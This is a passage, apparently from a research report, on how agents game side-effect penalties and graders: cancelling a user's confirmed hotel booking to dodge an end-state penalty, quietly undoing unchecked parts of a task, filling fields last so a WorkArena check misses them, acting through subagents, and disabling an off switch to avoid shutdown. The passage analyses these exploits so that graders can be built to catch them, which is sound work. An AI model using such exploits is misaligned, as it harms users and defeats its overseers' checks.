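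A badly chosen penalty weight doesn't explain the failures. For each version, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden performance. The discounted reachability measures still scored 0, so none of the eight weights led the agent to save the vase permanently. This makes sense in an environment where moving doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because the agent then gains by putting the vase back to avoid even a tiny penalty.

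### Why losses alone can leave nothing to offset

The two versions that reliably kept the vase safe are both undiscounted, and neither counts gains toward the penalty. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the agent can reach only states with a broken vase. After rescuing the vase, the agent can still reach those states by putting it back on the belt, and it can also reach all the states in which the vase is whole. The agent has lost nothing by the rescue, so the penalty is zero and there is nothing to offset.

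This no longer holds with discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a broken-vase state three steps away has a reachability of 0.99³, or about 0.97, instead of 1. Unreachability then penalizes the agent by about 0.03 per step, multiplied by the penalty weight, for as long as the vase stays whole. It also fails if the measure counts gains, because the rescue makes intact-vase states available that the baseline lacks, so the measure treats saving a vase much like breaking one.

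*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes the deviation measure as a filter for the properties of the baseline. The inaction baseline gives the agent an incentive to offset, and some measures filter it out. But no row of the table passes all three tests. With undiscounted unreachability, the agent pushes the box into a corner because the measure can't distinguish between irreversible changes of different sizes. With undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses, the agent disables the off switch.

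The filter would also be of little use for grading software agents. An undiscounted measure that counts only losses ignores everything the agent could reverse, which in a database is nearly everything. It would not penalize an agent for leaving a folder open to the public, because the agent could still close it. A state diff, by contrast, counts both new and missing records as changes, so it resembles the measures that led the agent to put the vase back.

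Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, found offsetting in agents that plan. In a similar world, their agent earns 1 for rescuing a vase before it reaches the end wall, with a hidden deduction of 2 if it puts the vase back. Most of their agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment. Both agents that combined such planning with the inaction baseline put the vase back. Turner and colleagues explain that the penalty would otherwise have kept accumulating while the vase stayed whole. Since these planners had a perfect model, poor training is unlikely to explain their offsetting.

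Their starting-state agent kept the vase safe but failed a different test when it blocked a pallet that was already on its way, which is another case of the sushi problem.

Another baseline, stepwise inaction, avoided offsetting in both sets of experiments. It is the state that would have resulted if the agent had replaced only its last action with doing nothing. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent receives no penalty for waiting, and putting the vase back would itself count as a change. With this baseline, all eight versions that Krakovna and colleagues tested kept the vase safe. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses it, partly because it avoids penalizing the effects of one action several times.

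### From the vase to a hotel booking

A tool-using agent has the same incentive if three conditions hold:

- the environment pays for success before the episode ends;
- the agent can still act afterwards;
- the final penalty counts the requested change as well as the side effects.

Suppose a simulated user asks an agent to book a hotel room. The agent makes the booking, the user looks up the reservation and confirms that it is right, and the confirmation pays a reward of 1. The booking has altered two records, by adding a reservation and marking the room as taken. At the end of the episode the grader compares the database with the starting snapshot and deducts 0.3 for each record that differs. The agent can cancel the booking with one more call, which costs 0.05. Leaving out the calls that every booking needs, the returns are:

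- keep the booking: 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.40
- cancel it after the confirmation: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

The agent gets more than twice as much for leaving the user without a room.

An agent that keeps the booking gets a return of W − P, where W is the reward and P is the penalty on the requested change. An agent that cancels it gets W − k, where k is the return lost by undoing the change. Cancelling therefore gives the higher return whenever k is less than P, whatever the value of W. If a designer raised the reward from 1 to 10 to discourage cancelling, the returns would be 9.40 for keeping the booking and 9.95 for cancelling it, and the gap would still be 0.55.

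The cleanup exploit has to meet a stricter condition than offsetting, because it must also score higher than a careful route that causes no side effect. With offsetting, the careful route is to make the booking and leave it alone, which incurs the penalty. An agent can therefore end up offsetting without having taken any shortcut.

In practice k is often small, because booking services provide a cancel function. Many would keep the reservation on file, however, and mark it as cancelled. In that case one of the two records still differs from the snapshot, and cancelling yields 1 − 0.05 − 0.3 = 0.65, which is less than before but still better than 0.40.

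The user may also have acted on the confirmation in the meantime. Naiff and Goel (2023) warn in *Low-impact agency* that reversing changes from long ago can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions based on them. Even a few minutes may be enough for a hotel guest to buy a non-refundable train ticket. If the agent then cancels the booking, the guest is worse off than if the agent had never made it.

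The end-state graders described earlier mostly avoid this problem. Under Thinkingbox and τ-bench, an agent that cancelled the booking would earn nothing, and Agent-Diff doesn't penalize the requested changes. The risk is greater when a designer combines a reward that arrives during the episode, such as a user's confirmation or a milestone score, with a general penalty for changing the database. A designer who tests the reward and the penalty separately would not see the problem.

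### Three ways to close the gap

A designer can remove any one of the three conditions. The returns in the booking example then become:

| Rule | Keep the booking | Cancel it afterwards | Never book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original rule | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Read success from the final state | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0 |
| End the episode on success | 0.40 | impossible | 0 |
| Exempt the requested records | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0 |

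A grader that reads success from the final state gives a reward of 1 only if the booking still exists when the episode ends. An agent that cancels the booking therefore uses an extra call and gets no reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, suggest an equivalent reward for the vase, which is 1 in every state where the vase is intact and 0 otherwise. The agent then loses reward by breaking the vase, and the task reward itself specifies which effects belong to the task.

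This fix doesn't remove the penalty on the requested change, so the agent may still avoid large tasks. If the user wanted a group booking that altered five records, keeping it would yield 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the agent would score higher by booking nothing. The fix also needs a state that shows whether the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues point out that some tasks have no such state, and the agent receives rewards at various points during the task. This is probably true of an agent that answers support requests all day.

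**Ending the episode on success** leaves the agent no time to undo the requested change. The gridworld experiments did something similar in the sushi and box worlds, where the episode ended when the agent reached its goal. The vase world ran for 20 steps regardless, which left time to put the vase back. The drawback for a software agent is that a conversation often continues after the first success. The user may also want a restaurant table, or the agent may have temporary files to delete, which is a kind of undoing that users want.

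Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, offers a variant that lets the episode continue and restarts the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. In the booking example, the new baseline would contain the reservation, so cancelling it would count as a new change. A side effect from before the confirmation would also become part of the new baseline, so an end-of-episode grader would have to penalize the changes so far each time it reset the baseline. The agent would then have 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 after the confirmation, and cancelling would reduce this to 0.40 − 0.05 − 0.6 = −0.25.

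**Exempting the requested records** is the only one of the three changes that stops penalizing the agent for making the requested change. Keeping the booking now yields the full 1. But cancelling it still yields 0.95, so the agent's only reason not to cancel is the 0.05 deduction for the extra call. Without that deduction, it would be indifferent. The exemption therefore works best together with a check that the requested change is present in the final state, which would lower the return for cancelling to −0.05 and leave the return for keeping the booking at 1. Agent-Diff's assertions do both, since they require the requested change to appear in the final diff and also exempt it.

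It is difficult to decide how much to exempt. Armstrong and Levinstein considered excluding an AI's output message from the impact penalty, but warned that this does not make the message itself safe. The Arbital page considers exempting everything that follows from completing the task, but argues that this allows too much. If the AI painted the cars with tiny machines that copy themselves, the spread of the machines would also follow from the painting. A hotel booking raises a milder version of the problem. If the grader ignores all changes to the reservation record, the agent can put the wrong name on it without penalty. If the grader exempts the reservation but does not exempt the change in the room's availability, the agent is still penalized 0.3 for a necessary part of the booking.

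### The starting snapshot in a static database

In the booking example, a grader that compares the final database with the starting snapshot is vulnerable to offsetting, even though the starting-state baseline kept the vase safe in every version of the experiment. In most of these test environments only the agent can change the database, so if it had done nothing, the final database would have been the same as the first. The starting snapshot is therefore also the inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues note that the two baselines coincide in their box world, where nothing moves unless the agent moves it.

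Comparing against the starting state protected the vase because the user wanted to preserve something that already existed and that the belt was about to destroy. Saving the vase kept the final state close to the starting state. In a booking task, the user wants a record that didn't exist before. Any baseline without that record counts the requested booking as a deviation, and both the starting snapshot and the inaction baseline lack it.

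A database can resemble the vase world if scheduled jobs can change it. Suppose a job will delete a customer's files at midnight, and the user asks the agent to stop it. The files exist in the starting snapshot but not in the inaction baseline. An agent penalized for deviations from the inaction baseline could cancel the job, collect its reward, and then schedule the job again to avoid the penalty. If the baseline were the starting snapshot, the agent would have a reason to keep the files.

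But the sushi problem also returns when the database has a clock or simulated colleagues. If colleagues add messages during the episode, those messages are missing from the starting snapshot, so an agent penalized for every difference has a reason to delete them. A designer who moves from a static copy to a simulation that changes on its own therefore can't keep the starting snapshot as the baseline without checking which changes the agent caused.

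### Undoing only the unchecked part

An agent doesn't always have to undo the whole task. Suppose the grader reads success from the final state, but its success check looks only for the reservation. The booking has also marked the room as taken, which the check ignores and the penalty counts. With one call the agent can mark the room as free again:

- leave both changes in place: 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.40
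- keep the reservation and free the room: 1 − 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.65

The success check passes, and the user has a reservation. But the hotel can now sell the same room to someone else, and the user may not find out until they reach the reception desk.

This form of offsetting has weaker requirements than full cancellation. The penalty only has to count some part of the requested change that the success check leaves out. The environment doesn't have to give the reward early, and the agent can free the room before it reports that the work is done. If the booking took two separate calls, the agent could skip the one that marks the room as taken and would have nothing to undo.

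Similarly, in Arbital's cancer example, the AI leaves the cancer cured because its task requires it, but reverses the fall in the death rate. That fall was the purpose of the cure but wasn't part of the instruction.

Partial undoing could affect Agent-Diff too, because of its closed-world rule. If the task's author forgot that a booking also changes the room's availability, an agent that did the job properly would score zero, and one that reversed the forgotten change could get full marks. The stricter the rule against extra changes, the more an agent can gain when an expected change is missing from the list. A designer can look for such omissions by running a correct solution through the grader and checking for penalties that an agent could offset.

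### How far the evidence reaches

Researchers have observed offsetting in gridworlds, both in agents that learn and in agents that plan. The booking case is derived from the scoring rule. We can be almost certain from the arithmetic which policy scores highest, but we can't infer how readily a language model would find that policy.

A language model would probably discover offsetting more slowly than the gridworld agents did. The Q-learning agent started with random moves in a tiny world, so it was bound to put the vase back on the belt sometimes. A language model starts out knowing a lot about what people want, and it would rarely cancel a booking that a user has just confirmed. The cleanup exploit is different because a tidy agent could easily find it by accident.

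Even if an agent cancelled a confirmed booking only once in every thousand episodes, a training run of 100,000 episodes would contain about a hundred such cases, each with a return of 0.95 instead of the 0.40 for an ordinary success. Partial undoing may be easier for the agent to discover, because freeing a room or clearing a flag looks like routine tidying and the user doesn't complain.

Full offsetting should be easy to find in a log of the agent's calls. A designer could search for bookings that the agent cancelled after the confirmation, in episodes where the simulated user isn't scripted to change their mind.

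## Why charging each step removes the incentive, and when it does not

The agent has an incentive to close the folder and to cancel the booking because the penalty depends on the final state, which the agent can still change. A designer can instead penalize each change as the agent makes it, and keep the penalty even if the agent later reverses the change. Turner and colleagues introduced a baseline with this property, the *stepwise inaction baseline*, as part of attainable utility preservation.

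To define it, write I(s) for the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step. In an environment without chance events, the three baselines at step t are:

- starting state: s′ₜ = s₀
- inaction: s′ₜ = I(I(… I(s₀))), with t steps of doing nothing
- stepwise inaction: s′ₜ = I(sₜ₋₁)

The stepwise baseline restarts from the actual previous state at every step, so it can differ from the current state only because of the agent's last action.

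In the vase world, suppose again that the rescue earns 10, and that the agent now loses 1 for any step whose result differs from that of doing nothing. It loses 1 for taking the vase off the belt, nothing for waiting, and another 1 for putting the vase back. The agent therefore gets 9 if it leaves the vase off the belt and 8 if it puts it back. With the inaction baseline and the same penalty, these returns were −5 and 6. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, because the agent is penalized for each transition only once, when it receives the reward for that transition, and reversing the effect later does not cancel the penalty.

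The stepwise baseline also doesn't penalize the agent when other people respond. If a colleague reads a shared report and replies the next day, the reply is in both the current state and the baseline.

### Measuring the effect of one step

A baseline still needs a deviation measure. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, is

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

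S is the set of all states and |S| is their number, so the formula is an average over every state s. R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x. It is the expected value of γᵣᴺ under the best policy for getting from x to y, where N is the number of steps needed and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent can't get from x to y, the reachability is 0. Because the formula takes the maximum with 0, states that have become easier to reach contribute 0. If γᵣ is 1 and there are 100 states, the measure is 0.30 for a step that cuts the agent off from 30 of them and 0.01 for a step that cuts it off from one.

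Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a set of other goals that the agent might have had. Its formulas are

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

total reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Here, s is the current state, a is the action, ∅ is doing nothing, R(s, a) is now the task reward, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Each i is one auxiliary goal, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Suppose three auxiliary goals are worth 4, 4 and 2 if the agent does nothing, and pushing a crate into a corner lowers the second to 1. The penalty is 3 and the scale is 10, so with Turner and colleagues' default λ of 0.67, the push lowers the agent's reward by about 0.2.

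The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues drew 30 at random by default and found that five could be enough. The penalty weight, λ, has to be chosen more carefully. The agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal once the episode ends, so the penalty for the step that reaches the goal equals the full scale it is divided by. Finishing a task worth 1 then yields 1 − λ, and if λ is above 1 the agent never finishes.

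The penalty uses the absolute value of the change in the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, so it counts gains as well as losses. Gains have to count because an agent that hides from its operators can pursue those goals better than one that they have switched off. If only losses counted, the agent could hide without penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues write relative reachability and attainable utility in a common form, as a weighted sum of f(V(s′) − V(s)), where V is either a reachability or an attainable reward. Relative reachability uses f(x) = max(x, 0), and attainable utility uses f(x) = |x|. Naiff and Goel describe the attainable utility penalty as a normalised distance between two lists of values, one for acting and one for doing nothing. The remedy works only because neither choice of f can produce a negative penalty, which means that no step can reduce the total.

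### How per-step charges can cancel

Suppose a designer who has an end-state grader decides to run it after every step. It might seem natural to charge the agent for whatever the step adds to the distance from the starting snapshot, and to credit it for whatever the step takes away. With Dₜ again standing for the penalty the agent would owe if the run stopped at step t, the charge is

signed charge = Dₜ − Dₜ₋₁

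This is equivalent to the deposit scheme. The sum of the charges over the episode *telescopes*, so every intermediate D cancels and only the end-state penalty Dₙ remains. The cleanup exploit therefore works exactly as before. The log would be misleading, though, because it would show a deduction of 0.5 when the agent opened the folder, which looks like a working per-step check, and then a credit of 0.5 two calls later that cancels it.

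The same cancellation is well known in reinforcement learning, where designers use it on purpose. *Reward shaping* means adding extra rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise have to wait until the end of a task to learn whether it did well. Extra rewards can distract the agent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer agent that gets a bonus for making contact with the ball, and may learn to touch it and let go again and again without trying to win. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

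F = γ · Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

where γ is the discount factor and Φ, the *potential*, is any function that assigns a number to each state. The discounted total over an episode of T steps is

F₀ + γ · F₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹ · Fₜ₌ₜ₋₁ = γᵀ · Φ(final state) − Φ(s₀)

The last term on the left is the extra reward for the final step, numbered T − 1 because the count starts at 0. The sum telescopes because each step adds γ times the potential of the state it reaches, and the next step, discounted by another factor of γ, subtracts the same amount.

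A signed charge is a reward of this kind with Φ = −D. D is zero at the starting snapshot, so the discounted total is −γᵀ times the final D. The total is therefore zero for any route that ends with the snapshot restored. In the folder example with γ = 0.99, the rewards are −0.495 for opening the folder, 0.005 for importing the report while the folder stays open, and 0.5 for closing the folder. Weighted by 1, 0.99 and 0.9801, these add up to zero.

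*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this result, which is commonly misread, fixes only the discounted sum of the rewards and charges around a loop, so single steps can still carry large ones. It also restates the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, which is that without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of extra reward for transitions, except a rescaling of the reward, is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

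Potential-based reward shaping is designed to leave the best policy unchanged, and a theorem guarantees that it does. That guarantee should concern anyone designing a side-effect penalty, which is meant to change the best policy. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) follows the usual rule that the potential must be zero once an episode has ended. Under that rule, the last step cancels any penalty still outstanding. Even an agent that left the folder open would have a total penalty of zero, so the penalty would be weaker than the end-state check it replaced.

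If the charge is simply Dₜ − Dₜ₋₁, without the γ, discounting weakens the cancellation only slightly. The refund for closing the folder comes two steps after the 0.5 charge for opening it, so discounting reduces it to 0.5 × 0.9801, or 0.49. The exploit loses 0.01 and keeps nearly all of its lead over the careful route.

### Charges without refunds

Two changes to the formula prevent the cancellation:

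one-sided charge = max(Dₜ − Dₜ₋₁, 0)

unsigned charge = |Dₜ − Dₜ₋₁|

A one-sided charge penalizes the agent only for moving away from the snapshot, while an unsigned charge penalizes it for moving in either direction. The table gives the returns for the folder, where the penalty for public access is 0.5, and for the hotel booking, where the penalty is 0.3 for each of two changed records.

| Route | Signed | One-sided | Unsigned |
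| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful route, folder never opened | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Folder opened, left open | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Folder opened, closed again | 0.85 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Booking kept | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Booking cancelled after the reward | 0.95 | 0.35 | −0.25 |

The careful route now wins under both the one-sided and the unsigned charge. Any penalty above 0.20, the shortcut's gain, makes the careful route the best of the three, whereas no end-state penalty could, however large.

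The choice between the two charges matters more for the booking. Under the one-sided charge, the agent has already been charged 0.6 for making the booking and gets nothing back for cancelling it, so cancelling is worse only by the 0.05 charged for the extra call. If calls carried no charge, the agent would be indifferent. Under the unsigned charge, cancelling is worse by 0.65. Both charges have a drawback, because an agent that has already opened the folder now scores higher by leaving it open, by 0.05 under the one-sided charge and 0.55 under the unsigned one.

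Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove a general version of the arithmetic. On any closed loop, the rises in a quantity must equal its falls, so the one-sided sum is exactly half of the unsigned sum, and both are above zero unless the quantity never changed. This is a defect in a bonus, which is what they were studying. In their example, an agent that gets a one-sided bonus for approaching a goal can step back and forth between two squares and collect a discounted total of about 2.0, roughly as much as it would get for reaching the goal. They trained 20 agents with such a bonus, and none learned the task. If a loop adds reward under a bonus, the equivalent charge would subtract it, which is what a designer needs to deter an agent from opening and closing a folder. Their experiment didn't test charges.

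What the designer measures at each step also matters. Suppose the agent has made one folder public and can move the public link to another folder with a single call. The call leaves the number of public folders at one, so D doesn't change and even the unsigned charge is zero, although the second folder is newly exposed. The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the new state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. In a database that only the agent changes, that is the previous state, so the comparison finds two changes, one for each folder.

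The steps must also be small enough that the grader checks the state between the agent's actions. If the agent can submit a script that opens the folder, imports the report and closes the folder, and the grader looks only before and after the script, the whole exploit happens within one step and goes unpenalized.

### Reversible changes at a price of zero

Some deviation measures would leave the incentive to use the exploit in place even with the stepwise baseline. With γᵣ = 1, relative reachability does not penalize anything the agent can reverse, so neither opening nor closing the folder is penalized. The exploit then scores 0.85 and the careful route 0.70.

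Discounting penalizes reversible changes, but only slightly. Suppose the measure is unreachability, defined as 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), with γᵣ = 0.99. After the agent opens the folder, the baseline state with the folder closed is one step away, so unreachability is 0.01. For an irreversible change it is 1. To make the penalty for opening the folder exceed 0.20, the designer would need a penalty weight above 20. An agent that had to send an email, which nobody can unsend, would then incur a penalty above 20 for doing as the user asked.

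A measure of this kind can still catch a leak if the state records it. If the environment simulates a stranger who downloads the salary list, the agent can't return to a state in which nobody outside has a copy. The measure counts every such state as lost, even if the agent closes the folder afterwards. But the designer then has to simulate the stranger, with a realistic chance of the stranger appearing. A direct penalty for making a folder public, whatever happens next, needs no such simulation, but someone must decide in advance that public access is dangerous.

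### Effects that arrive later

A comparison over a single step also misses delayed harm. Vika gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later the vase is still whole. By the time it hits the ground, the stepwise baseline starts from a state in which the vase is already falling, so the vase breaks in the baseline too and the agent receives no penalty. Similarly, an agent could schedule a job to delete a customer's files at midnight. The agent would be penalized for adding a row to a table of jobs, but not for the deletion.

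Turner and colleagues give an example in which the penalty is much smaller than the action's real effect. The operators will shut the agent down unless it disables the off switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because its value is calculated as if the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal from the next step, which means disabling the switch then. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, although staying on is worth 250 more than being off.

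The remedy is the *inaction rollout*, a prediction of what follows from a state if the agent does nothing from then on. The designer compares a rollout from the current state with one from the baseline. For the dropped vase, the first rollout ends with a broken vase and the second with a whole one, so the agent is penalized for the breakage when it lets go.

Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later moment. This is simple to compute but misses anything that happens after that moment. Their agent with nine-step rollouts passed all five of their tests, including the one for shutdown, which the version without rollouts failed. Krakovna and colleagues use every later moment, with weights that shrink over time:

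rollout value(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s) + γ · V(I(s)) + γ² · V(I(I(s))) + …]

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. If V is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken, then a vase that breaks k steps after the agent's action lowers the rollout value by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, the agent receives 0.98 of the full penalty for a vase that breaks after two steps, but less than 0.01 of the full penalty for files that a job deletes after 500 steps. An agent could therefore reduce its penalty by delaying the damage.

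Rollouts also need a model of the environment. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of what would happen if the agents did nothing. A grader in a sandbox can work this out by copying the database and running the clock forward, but nobody can do that with a real company to find out who would open a folder.

Lindner and colleagues object that an inaction rollout assumes the agent does nothing after its current action. An agent that jumps can't plan its landing, because it never lands in the rollout. An agent that takes a website offline for a two-minute update would be penalized as though the site stayed offline permanently. They suggest running the rollout with a different policy, such as the agent's own.

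That would make the prediction more accurate but also bring back the cleanup exploit. If the rollout follows the agent's own plan, the folder is open in only the first two states. Those states carry about 2% of the weight when γ is 0.99, so the charge for opening the folder falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Under a one-sided charge, the exploit then yields 0.84, well above what the careful route yields. The inaction rollout treats a brief exposure as permanent. This is unfair to an agent with good reasons for the exposure, but it is also why the rollout deters the shortcut.

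### When doing nothing causes harm

The stepwise baseline treats inaction as safe. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where an agent that does nothing at any moment will crash. The agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash. The same is true of any other damage that a crash would have caused.

With rollouts and a measure that counts gains, the opposite error occurs on the same road. Each turn of the wheel prevents a crash and so counts as a large effect, which means the agent is penalized at every bend. The ordinary inaction baseline avoids this problem if the car was parked when the agent started, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it also fails if the agent takes over a moving car.

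They see a related difficulty in environments where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, as with the weather. Almost anything the agent does will make the future very different from what it would have been had the agent done nothing. A high penalty weight stops the agent from acting at all, while a weight low enough to let it act may also let it do real damage.

A better default action would help. The car's default could be to follow the road, though Krakovna and colleagues note that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggests training a simple policy for what normally happens and using it instead of inaction.

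Most database tasks avoid the problem because nothing happens to a customer's order if the agent pauses. Agents that keep something running do face it. An agent that restarts a failing payment service every hour is in the same position as the driver, and an unsigned charge with rollouts would penalize each restart.

### Acting through a subagent

Armstrong, who had proposed the low-impact penalty with Levinstein, raised a more basic objection in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. An agent that does nothing always matches its own baseline, so it incurs no penalty. It can therefore build a *subagent*, a second machine or program that pursues the same task, and then do nothing for the rest of the episode. Whatever the subagent does also happens in the baseline, so the agent is penalized only for the steps it took to build the subagent.

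Krakovna replied that this is another delayed effect, and that rollouts should detect it. The rollout from the moment of creation includes everything the subagent later does, while the rollout from the baseline has no subagent. In Armstrong's example, the rollouts fail to detect the subagent because the auxiliary goal rewards only the agent itself for pressing a certain button, and the subagent never goes near that button. A designer could choose auxiliary goals that the subagent's activity would affect, such as reaching any state other than the one before the subagent was created.

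Armstrong objected that choosing such goals requires a general way to recognise a subagent, which he thinks may be impossible. Krakovna answered that the designer only has to recognise the state before the subagent existed. Armstrong's stronger objection is that the penalty for creating a subagent has to exceed the penalty for the other ways of doing the task, and a capable subagent could arrange its behaviour to keep the measured effect small. Krakovna conceded that building a subagent could benefit the agent on the winding road. The agent would be penalised once for creating the subagent instead of at every bend.

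The dispute depends partly on what the deviation measure refers to. Attainable utility measures what the agent itself could achieve, and a subagent can change the world without changing that. Armstrong calls a measure *non-indexical* if it refers only to the world, and he shows that an agent gains nothing by using a subagent against such a measure when the baseline is inaction from the start. A state diff is non-indexical because it records a deleted file as missing regardless of who deleted it.

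For a tool-using agent, the subagent could be as simple as a script on a server. Suppose the script waits a minute, opens the folder, imports the report and closes the folder again. If the grader charges only for the agent's own calls, it charges for creating the script but not for what the script does. The end-state comparison finds the script, unless the agent has deleted it, but misses the exposure. To catch the exposure, the grader must log every write to the database during the episode, whichever program made it. In a sandbox where nothing happens unless the agent starts it, the grader can charge all of those writes to the agent. If the sandbox contains simulated colleagues, the grader has to work out which writes the agent caused.

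## Step-level checks in simulated tool environments

Several simulated environments already record what an agent does between the starting and final snapshots. Their designers mostly wanted to catch unrequested changes in general, and none tested an agent that restores things to avoid a penalty. But their rules are precise enough to work out how each would treat an agent that opens a folder, imports a report and closes the folder again.

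### Comparing every write with an authorized set

One approach is to list the writes the user has authorized and compare everything the agent does with the list. *Task Success Is Not Enough* does this in a benchmark called SABENCH, which has 201 office tasks involving email, a calendar and support tickets. A program goes through the agent's tool calls, keeps the writes that succeeded, and reduces each one to five items: the tool, the action, the object, the names of the changed fields, and whether the write reaches anyone outside the workspace. The "collateral damage" of a run τ is

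CD(τ) = set(W(τ)) ∖ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

W(τ) is the sequence of writes, and set(W(τ)) is the same writes without order or repetition. The symbol ∖ removes the writes the user authorized (A_explicit) and the allowed bookkeeping (A_implicit). The only bookkeeping allowed is marking a message as read when the agent also replies to, forwards, archives, deletes or moves it.

The program checks whether the agent did the task by replaying the writes in order from the starting state and testing the result against the goal. In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's complaint about a slow service, and a support ticket about the same problem is open. Four of the eleven models tested sent the reply and also commented on the ticket. These runs met the goal, but the comment was unauthorized.

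A cleanup exploit would count as collateral damage. Opening the folder adds an unauthorized write to the set, and closing it can't remove that write, because the formula has no subtraction. SABENCH has no shared folders, but an agent there could create a calendar event and cancel it, with the same result.

The formula is weaker against offsetting. Suppose the user asks the agent to move a meeting to 11 o'clock, and the agent moves it and then moves it back. Both writes have the same tool, action, object and field names, and the log entries leave out the values, so the second write looks as authorized as the first. The goal check catches this case because, after replay, the meeting is at the old time. An agent could get past both checks only by reversing an authorized change that the goal doesn't mention.

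Each of the eleven models attempted each task once, giving 2,211 runs, and 15.2% of them included unauthorized writes. Many of these came from 45 tasks with an ambiguous request, such as forwarding Alice's email when she has sent two with the same subject. The agent is supposed to ask which one the user means, so any write before asking counts as unauthorized. Unauthorized writes occurred in 38.8% of runs on the ambiguous tasks and 8.4% of runs on the others. Among runs that met the goal, the rate was 12.8%, or 4.1% with the ambiguous tasks excluded.

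These figures count unauthorized writes but not how many of them the agents later reversed. Half of the affected runs included a write visible to someone outside the workspace, often an email, which the agent couldn't have taken back.

The list of authorized writes is also open to dispute. Three people who didn't know the program's verdicts judged whether the user had permitted each of 106 writes. They reached a clear majority on only 78, and agreed with the program on 72 of those. The other 28 matter more if a designer turns the check into a training penalty, because the agent would then learn from those unclear cases too.

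### Grading a web form after every action

A designer can also run the grader repeatedly during the episode. BrowserGym, the software that runs WorkArena's browser tasks, does this after every step. Abrich tested how well this works in the audit of AppWorld and WorkArena.

The audit adapts mutation testing, in which software engineers deliberately add faults to a program to check whether its tests detect them. Abrich edited correct runs, executed them, and inspected the stored data separately before calling the benchmark's grader. This inspection matters because a run that looks faulty can be harmless. In AppWorld, Abrich repeated the last write in 48 tasks, and 39 of the edited runs passed. In 33 of those, the repeat had added no further write. The other six were confirmed duplicates, of which three sent an extra payment request and three added the same song to a queue twice.

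In 29 of the 249 published AppWorld runs where an agent created a payment request, the agent sent the same request twice, though all 29 runs failed the task. Abrich also worked out from the formulas of three training methods that the six duplicates would earn the same reward as correct runs.

The 36 WorkArena runs that passed with an extra field come from 84 planned pairs, each with one edited and one correct run. The other 48 pairs were unusable. As with the duplicates, the unrequested change was still present at the end, so neither count covers changes that were undone before the end.

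WorkArena guards against changes to extra fields with a script on the page that sets a flag when any field outside the task changes. The grader gives a reward of 0 if the flag is set. According to Abrich's description, the script never clears the flag, and a designer needs this property to guard against the cleanup exploit. An agent that filled in an extra field, moved on, and then came back to empty it would still lose the reward, even though the saved record would look right.

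Unfortunately, submitting the form loads a new page, and the flag usually disappears with the old one. Abrich therefore tried calling the grader after every field entry, with 12 different extra fields:

| Extra field | Filled in first | Filled in last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop-down menu | 4 of 4 got no reward | 4 of 4 got no reward |
| Text, or a link to another record | 8 of 8 got no reward | 8 of 8 got full reward |

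Abrich thinks the cause is timing. A drop-down menu registers a change as soon as the agent picks an option, but a text or link field registers it only when the cursor leaves the field. If the agent fills in such a field first, the cursor leaves when the agent moves to the next field, and the next check finds the flag. If the agent fills it in last, the cursor leaves only when the agent clicks the submit button. The flag is then set but wiped almost immediately, before the grader can read it.

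Just before submission, the flag was set in all four drop-down runs and in none of the eight others, which fits this explanation. But the explanation isn't complete, because in two runs the flag was still set after submission and Abrich doesn't know why.

The repaired grader stored the flag in the browser's storage, outside the page. It rejected all 12 runs with an extra field and accepted all 12 correct ones. The experiment shows that a grader can run after every step and still miss a change if the evidence disappears before the next check. Abrich trained no model, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would learn to fill in the extra field last.

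### Counters and logs that cleanup can't reset

A grader can run only at the end of an episode and still get some information about the path if the environment keeps a tally that the agent can't reduce. AppWorld keeps a counter for each database table and raises it whenever a write adds, updates or removes a row. Abrich used these counters to confirm the duplicates. If an agent opened a folder and closed it again, the folder table's counter would rise by two, but a comparison of snapshots would find no difference.

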